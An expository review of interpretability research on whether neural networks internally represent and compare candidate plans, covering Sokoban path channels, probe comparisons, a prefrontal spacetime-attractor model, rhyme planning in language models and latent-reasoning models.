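Taufeeque and colleagues traced this growth in the weights of another network with the same design. They inspected its 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels. A box-right channel, for example, is active at squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term ones predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

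Suppose a box stands a few squares to the left of a target. The network builds its route as follows:

1. **Starting.** Weights that read the board activate the box-right channel at the box and next to the target.
2. **Extending.** One set of weights copies the activation a square further to the right, starting from the box. Another copies it a square further to the left, starting from the target. Weaker weights copy activations into channels for other directions, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
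3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets contribute negative values, which keep the route from running past them.
4. **Pruning.** If a route runs into a wall, the weights that extended it also spread the negative value back along it, and the last part of the route disappears.
5. **Settling.** If short-term channels for two directions are active at the same square, each inhibits the other until only one remains.

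The extension weights encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of the rules of Sokoban. But a network could use the same kind of spreading to compute a state feature, such as each square's distance from a target. The evidence that path channels represent options comes mostly from pruning and settling, because in these steps the network can reject a route.

In one large Sokoban level, the network extended a route backwards from the target. The route went straight through a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread back towards the junction and the route weakened. A different branch grew from the junction until it met the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to complete it through the wall.

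They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at places where a path activation had fallen by more than half just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the fall in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. The lower figure is expected, because short-term activations also fall when another direction inhibits them.

The network represents a specific route, and a later computation detects that the route fails. The intervention shows that this detection causes the route's representation to disappear. The evidence from chess did not show such a sequence. However, the computation mainly detects whether a route is physically possible.

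The mechanism also makes the false-wall explanation of the earlier interventions more plausible. Walls put negative values into path channels, and adding "never" to a square may have a similar effect. The edit could then make the network prune the short route as if a wall blocked it. In that case, the edit would change the result of an evaluation inside the path channels, but it might not change the network's separate representation of where the walls are. Probes for walls could check whether that representation changes.

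### Two equal routes

Taufeeque and colleagues also built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. The path channels showed both routes on the first step. The routes grew from both ends, and the box's square had similar activations for "down" and "right". Over the next two steps, "down" became dominant and the other route faded.

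A small lead can decide the outcome. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and each update raises the leader by half the gap between them and lowers the other by the same amount. The gap doubles with each update, so after five updates it has grown from 0.02 to 0.64, with "down" at 0.83 and "right" at 0.19. The real network's updates are more complicated, but they amplify differences in a similar way.

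Removing the connections between the box-down and box-right channels left both routes active, so the routes compete inside the network. This result concerns the activations themselves, before the network computes any probabilities, whereas in Cruz's chess experiments one move's probability could rise just because another's logit had fallen.

The two routes are also hard to explain as forecasts. The agent can push the box off its starting square in only one direction at a time, so at least one of the forecasts would be wrong. The representation of the losing route also fades as the network settles on the other, although the board has not changed. A state feature that marked which routes are open would not explain this, because both routes are still open.

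Neither route is better in this case, so it provides little evidence about how the network evaluates route quality. The network chooses "down" because the connections that reinforce that direction are slightly stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with unequal routes. They placed two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, in the network's starting activations. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route because that route reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter route.

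The network seems to choose short routes mainly because they usually connect first. Training penalized every step the agent took, but the path channels don't appear to store a route's length or total penalty. The network can rank routes by the order in which they connect, without measuring either quantity. This is still a form of evaluation, because walls and distances affect the result, but it can select the worse route if that route starts forming earlier.

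### Path channels, next-action channels and probes

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the agent depends on its stored routes by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the channels recompute their values from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Doing it to a random set of 37 path channels reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

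Eight of the other channels represent the agent's next action. Four, one for each direction, combine information from the path channels to pick out the move at the agent's current square. The other four spread the result over the whole grid, where the output stage reads it. These commitment signals predict the next action almost perfectly but are little use for predicting anything later.

To compare the groups, the researchers edited activations at 10,000 steps and measured how often they could make the agent take a different action that they had chosen:

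| Activations edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes and the agent | 88.1% |
| Path channels for boxes only | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent only | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for boxes | 82.5% |
| Probe directions for the agent | 20.7% |

Searching for the activations with the strongest effect on the next action would find the commitment signals but miss the routes. Path channels have less effect because the routes they represent still have to pass through later processing, where they can be rejected in favor of another route. The agent's own path channels score lowest partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included steps when it was.

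The last two rows are for probes that earlier researchers had trained. Taufeeque and colleagues found that these probes gave weight to path channels but also to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Training produces both kinds of weight because anything correlated with the plan helps the probe predict it. The extra weights make the probe less effective for editing the network. If a probe has a weight of 0.6 on a path channel and 0.8 on a correlated channel that doesn't affect the action, adding the probe's weights to the activations changes the path channel by only 0.6, and the larger change has no effect on the action.

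The evidence of this problem is much stronger for the agent's movements than for the boxes'. The scores for boxes, 82.5% and 86.3%, are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. For the agent's movements, the path channels did more than twice as well as the probes.

The low score of 20.7% is compatible with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved with a probe for the agent's movements, because their test was easier. They used a different network and repeatedly edited several squares, in levels designed to have a second route. The test that gave 20.7% required an immediate change of action in ordinary levels. A probe direction can include enough of the right channels to pass the easier test while also including many irrelevant ones.

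Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the positions of the agent, boxes, targets and floor could predict each path channel's activations. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was below 0.2 for every channel. When they added future moves as predictors, it rose to about 0.66 for the box channels. More complicated features of the board, such as whether a path is open, could still explain some of the remaining variation.

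Four other networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar path channels and extension weights, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition. The account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route.

### One activation with three jobs

A sceptic could object that path channels don't fit the distinction between candidates, predictions and values. The same activation in a box-right channel marks part of a possible route, predicts that the agent will push a box to the right, and determines by its strength whether the agent chooses that push over the alternatives. Calling it a candidate representation may therefore seem arbitrary.

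Following the activation over time makes it easier to separate predicting an action from representing a candidate action. While two routes are competing, activation on the losing route represents a possible push but is a poor prediction, because the agent won't make that push. Once the competition is over, the remaining activation predicts the push well and begins to act like a commitment. Claims about path channels therefore need to specify the tick, just as claims about a transformer need to specify the layer.

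The definition of a candidate also doesn't require the network to represent the option and its score in different places. The channel and the square identify the push, and the size of the activation gives its current support. That support can rise or fall without changing which push is represented.

The objection applies more strongly to Taufeeque and colleagues' comparison of the path activations to a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. Other things being equal, a value function for their training task should score a 13-square route lower than a 7-square one. The activations instead reflect how strongly a route has connected to a target, along with built-in biases toward some directions. They therefore work as scores in the competition between routes but don't estimate reward.

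This matters for Taufeeque and colleagues' larger claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. There is good evidence that the network produces routes, checks whether they are possible and selects among them. It is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective, which the definition also requires. The objective could be described as connecting boxes to targets, since routes end and gain support at targets. But the preference for short routes comes from how fast activations spread, and no activation seems to represent it.

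### Settling on a future without listing options

Neuroscientists have proposed a related mechanism for the prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for planning. In their 2026 model, the spacetime attractor, each neuron represents being at a certain place after a certain number of moves. For example, one neuron might represent being at the top-left square in three moves, and another being at the square next to it in four.

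Two neurons excite each other if a single move connects their places and times. Neurons for different places at the same time inhibit each other, since the animal can't be in two places at once. The network also receives the current location and the reward available at each place and time as input. Its activity is spread out at first, then settles into a stable pattern that represents one future path. The animal takes the first step of that path.

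The model compares places at each step, and the connections between steps make the chosen places form a connected path, so it never lists complete paths and scores them one by one. On a four-by-four grid, a plan for six future steps needs only 16 × 6 = 96 neurons, although there are up to 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves. If two places are equally active at step two and two more at step three, the activity doesn't show which belong to the same path.

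When two separate paths lead to a goal, both are active at first, and which one the model settles on varies from run to run. When one path is shorter, the model usually settles on that one, but if it starts close to the longer path, it stays there. The Sokoban network behaved similarly when it started with two unfinished routes. In both cases, the result depends on how the activity develops as well as on which path is better.

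The researchers also trained ordinary recurrent networks to choose moves on grids where the rewards varied with place and time. Although training only rewarded the right next move, the networks came to represent several future steps at once. The connections between activity for one step and the next correlated at 0.91 with the map of which squares were neighbours, compared with 0.72 for maps of other mazes. In one test, the researchers strongly stimulated the activity for a single place on the worse of two paths. The network switched to that whole path, including steps they hadn't stimulated, and switched back when the stimulation stopped.

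Whether the spacetime attractor counts as internal search depends on what qualifies as a candidate. If candidates must be complete paths, it does not count, and its designers contrast it with methods that simulate one path after another. But the places that compete at a given step nearly meet the definition of candidates. Each is a possible result of acting, rewards and neighbouring steps raise or lower its support, and most lose. The model is still a theory about the brain, and existing recordings can't confirm it.

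The Sokoban network falls between this model and a conventional search. It stores moves at individual squares and has no separate activation for each complete route. But it can follow a route to a dead end, prune it and try another branch, which is closer to how a search program backtracks. Researchers who looked only for activations representing complete plans would probably miss the candidates in both systems.

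The stimulation experiment suggests a test for Sokoban. In the level with two equal routes, a researcher could wait until one route has faded, then strengthen one square in its middle. The rest of the faded route should return and compete again if the network represents a route as a connected whole, but only that square should change if the network represents each square separately.

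## Planned words in language models

Researchers know where to look for a planned route in a network that plays Sokoban, because its activations correspond to the squares of the board. A language model acts by producing the next word (or word fragment), and its architecture has no dedicated place for words it might produce later. If it represents a later word, that representation must be in the activations at positions it has already processed.

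Suppose a model has to write a second line that rhymes with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Activations at the end of the first line could help predict the last word of the second in at least three ways. They might be state features that describe the text so far, such as the mention of a carrot and the final sound of "grab it". The rhyme sound works much like a legal-move feature, since it limits the last word without determining it. The activations might instead encode a prediction that the second line will end with "rabbit". Or they might represent "rabbit" as a candidate that the model can still replace with a better one.

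### Preparing for later words

Why would activations contain information about later words at all? As in the Othello networks, training rewards the computation at each position for helping with later predictions as well as the next one. If ℓⱼ is the penalty for the prediction at position j, and θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, the training signal for the computation at position i is

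Σ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ, summed over all j ≥ i.

The term with j = i comes from predicting the next word, and the other terms come from later predictions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations for why a model's hidden state contains information useful for later words. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something now that is useful only later. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that best predict the next word also help predict later ones. To measure pre-caching, they trained "myopic" models without the gradient terms from losses at later positions and checked how much worse these models performed.

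The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. At each step, the model receives a random number x and a switch. It has to output x if the switch is off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute each one when its number arrives, before the sine is needed. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary text, the gap between the two kinds of model was small for GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation, but it was no longer negligible for the larger Pythia 2.8B.

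Rofin and colleagues, however, later found a large gap when they trained tiny models on children's stories. Myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. In Gemma 2 2B, they also removed features one at a time and compared the effects on the next word and on later words. The features that mattered mostly for later words contributed less than the others to a linear map that predicts several words ahead. So pre-caching seems to help models write coherent text, but a probe that forecasts later words may rely mainly on breadcrumbs.

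The contrast concerns why a model learned a feature, not whether the feature describes the text or represents an option. A rhyme sound stored at the end of a line is mostly useful later, so it could easily be a pre-cached state feature.

How far ahead a model's activations can be used to predict its text depends heavily on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured the mutual information between a compressed summary of a model's computation and the words it then produced. For an artificial grammar, the summary carried information mainly about the next few words, but for path-finding puzzles it carried information about words much further ahead. In general text, Ma and Rui found that probes predicting eight words ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Their probes for the rhyme word of a couplet did far better at about the same distance, which is one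 reason researchers have concentrated on rhymes.

### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The best-known experiment is by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the carrot line to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its most likely reply was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it arrived at "rabbit", they approximated the model's computation with 30 million sparse features and traced which features raised the activation of others.

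Features active on "it" activated features for the rhyme sound. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The features for possible endings then helped activate features at the end of the line that make the model output "rabbit".

The researchers changed these features and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines that ended in "habit", with different words leading up to it. They also suppressed both words and inserted a feature for "green" from another poem, one position at a time. This changed the prediction for the last word only when they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line, where they supported the word "like" through features for comparisons.

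In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an inserted word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their feature set may not include some of the planned words.

A description of the first line can't explain these results. "Rabbit" and "habit" fit the same rhyme after the same line, yet each has its own features, as the matched-situations test requires. Both sets of features are active at once in a single text, and the model doesn't write "habit" unless someone intervenes. Topic alone can't explain this either, because a carrot might suggest rabbits but has little to do with habits.

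The edits are weaker evidence that the model evaluates its options. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so a model that checked the inserted word against the rhyme should have dropped it. After a first line ending in "light", the edited model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which is how it would behave if the edit acted as a commitment signal. But a strong enough edit can override an evaluation, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that Lindsey and colleagues did not report a numerical strength for theirs. Inserting "green" at a range of strengths, after lines that it does and doesn't rhyme with, would show whether a stronger edit is needed when it doesn't rhyme.

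### Rivals, or two likely endings?

As with the two lines in Cruz's chess puzzles, the output formula alone could produce the switch from "rabbit" to "habit", because lowering one word's logit raises the other's probability. The switch does not by itself show that a second candidate replaced the first.

A forecast of the last word can also settle on one ending without comparing how good the endings are. If the model is unsure of the ending, it can predict the next word by averaging over the possibilities:

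P(next word) = Σ P(ending) × P(next word | ending).

Suppose the model gives "rabbit" a 60% probability of ending the line and "habit" 40%, and that "like" has a 50% chance of coming next in lines that end with "rabbit" and a 5% chance in lines that end with "habit". The overall probability of "like" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. Once the model outputs "like", the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.30 / 0.32, or about 94%, and that of "habit" falls to about 6%. This shift comes from the choice of "like" at the output, where the model chooses one word at a time.

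On this account, "rabbit" and "habit" are both likely, as several legal moves are in Othello-GPT, except that their probabilities differ. The published evidence fits this account about as well as it fits one in which the words compete. Lindsey and colleagues describe positive connections from the possible endings to the final word, and they don't report that "rabbit" features suppress "habit" features. Their method would miss some kinds of competition, because it treats the model's attention patterns as fixed.

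The two words would also have less opportunity to compete than routes in the Sokoban network, which can revise a route over many steps. A transformer doesn't update the activations at the line break after it moves to later tokens, so the words would have to compete in the later layers at that position, or at later positions that attend to it.

To look for scoring, researchers could write first lines for which two words fit the rhyme but one would make the couplet nonsensical. If the model proposes endings and then evaluates them, the feature for the nonsensical ending should appear in earlier layers at the line break and weaken in later ones. To test whether endings compete, researchers could strengthen one ending's feature and measure the activation of the other ending's feature, rather than that ending's probability.

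### A rhyme sound is easier to change than a word

Most of the follow-up studies changed the rhyme instead of a particular word. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines that end with one sound, such as "-ight", subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as it ended with the correct rhyme without this change. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in such models.

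However, the edit could work even if the model doesn't represent any ending. It could make the model's representation of the first line false, just as editing the cheese channels gives the maze agent false information.

In an appendix experiment that comes closer to testing for options, Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards "night" or "light" after a first line that ended in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a feature for the sound can't favour either. The steering changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering towards rhyme sounds had. The experiment used only one first line, and the steering directions came from only a handful of examples, but the result suggests that these models represent the required sound more firmly than a particular word.

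The mechanism in Gemma 3 27B is also consistent with the model representing the first line rather than a planned word. When Ma and Rui patched the line break with activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, up to 63% of the new lines switched to that rhyme. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads, three of which attend almost entirely to the last word of the first line. Patching only the information these five heads carry from that word to the line break produced the other rhyme in 57% of lines. The heads probably carry the word's sound.

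In smaller models, the line break seems to have very little effect on the rhyme. Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using the same kind of edit as Lindsey and colleagues. For every pair of poem and inserted word where the edit had a detectable effect, the effect was strongest at the last position before the rhyme word. When Jacopin edited the line break and let the models write the whole line, the inserted word came first in 703 of 720 lines and the rhyme stayed the same. The edited features act like commitment signals, since they make the model output a word immediately.

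Jacopin had selected features for their direct effect on the output, which makes this result more likely. In a second test without that bias, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the change.

Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), presented the effect at the last position as a replication of the planning site in Claude, but a correction in July 2026 withdrew that part of the claim. The paper also reports that rhyme words appear in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B and disappear before the output, which it describes as search without commitment. "Interim output" is a safer description, as with the chess network's overridden sacrifices, because nothing shows that a later layer evaluated those words.

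### Working backwards from a later word

If a model represents a later word in advance, it can choose earlier words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes this in its definition of planning, which requires the representation of a later word to cause the model to produce both that word (forward planning) and a context in which the word fits (backward planning). For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" early, but it would write "is" next anyway, so there is no backward planning.

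One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Removing these features made "an" less likely where the model had chosen it correctly, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a". Both changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to choose by default.

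This is good evidence that a later word influences an earlier one. It doesn't show that the model compares several possible later words, but the task could be adapted to test this. "Bookkeeper" also fits the example, but takes "a" instead of "an". If the model represented both jobs, a researcher could strengthen the "bookkeeper" features and check whether the "accountant" features weaken or only the article changes.

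Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and replaced the rhyme features at the end of each line with those from another couplet. Larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for the correct rhyme without the replacement. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the second lines written under this edit and had the models complete them, still steered towards the new rhyme. The models produced that rhyme no more often than when they completed the original lines, so the earlier words had apparently not set it up. In most cases, the model began the line with little preparation and retrieved the rhyme sound near the end.

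Maar and colleagues reached a more positive result with a similar test. They also removed the last word, but they removed the first line and the steering as well. The models restored the new rhyme almost as often as the usual rhyme in ordinary lines. This version seems more sensitive, because only the words of the second line can indicate the rhyme. With the steering still on, as in Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model can find the rhyme regardless of the line's wording.

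A model can plan backward successfully without comparing endings. It could learn that "bathed in golden" works well when the line needs to rhyme with "-ight", just as a chess network could learn which sacrifices tend to work. However, Hanna and Ameisen found features for specific words that were active a little early, such as one for "night" before the phrase "in the night", though only in a small minority of couplets.

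*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition. A feature counts as planning only if its output direction points to a word the model produces later, and suppressing the feature changes the next word, changes at least one word in between and removes the later word. When Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", no feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised.

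The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. One task was to build the largest number from a list of digits. The model began by writing "digits" because a feature for "sort" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model started with "max" instead, never sorted the list and failed the task.

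Their criteria can't detect a rejected option, because the later word must come from text the model produced. Anything they find could therefore be an early commitment to that word. Among these studies, only Lindsey and colleagues clearly report features for an ending that the model didn't write. The follow-ups also used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and several of their measures increase with model size, so weak results in small models are poor evidence about the largest current ones.

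### Several steps in one hidden thought

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two models, COCONUT and CODI, that reason without writing down their steps. An ordinary language model turns its final activations into a word, which becomes its next input. For a fixed number of steps, COCONUT and CODI instead feed the activations h back in directly as g(h), where g either leaves them unchanged or is a learned function. Training gradually replaces COCONUT's written steps with hidden ones, and teaches CODI to compress written reasoning into hidden steps.

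A model that reasons in hidden steps could mix several things in one step, whereas a written step has to name just one. Two surveys, *The Latent Space* (2026) and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), report that such models can keep several lines of reasoning in one set of activations. *The Latent Space* compares this to breadth-first search, which explores all the branches of a problem one level at a time.

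Newer evidence is less favourable. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) used probes and early readings of the output to look for several candidate solutions within a hidden step. It found signs of them only in models trained from scratch to reason in hidden steps. In models that had first learned from ordinary text, the mixture of candidates either collapsed to one or went unused, and the models found shortcuts instead. The paper suggests that training on ordinary text biases a model towards committing to a single word.

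Even when several steps are represented together, they may not be options. Suppose a model must find a path through a network of towns, and its first hidden step represents both towns that a road connects to the start. The activations might be a state feature for "reachable in one step", since an observer could read the same two towns off the map, or a forecast split between two likely answers. They would represent candidates if later steps extended the path through each town separately and lowered the support for one that led nowhere.

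A researcher could test this by closing a road further along one of the paths. Both towns would still be reachable in one step, so the first hidden step might look the same. If the model is searching, support for the blocked path should fall in later steps, and restoring that support should make the model more likely to answer with that path.
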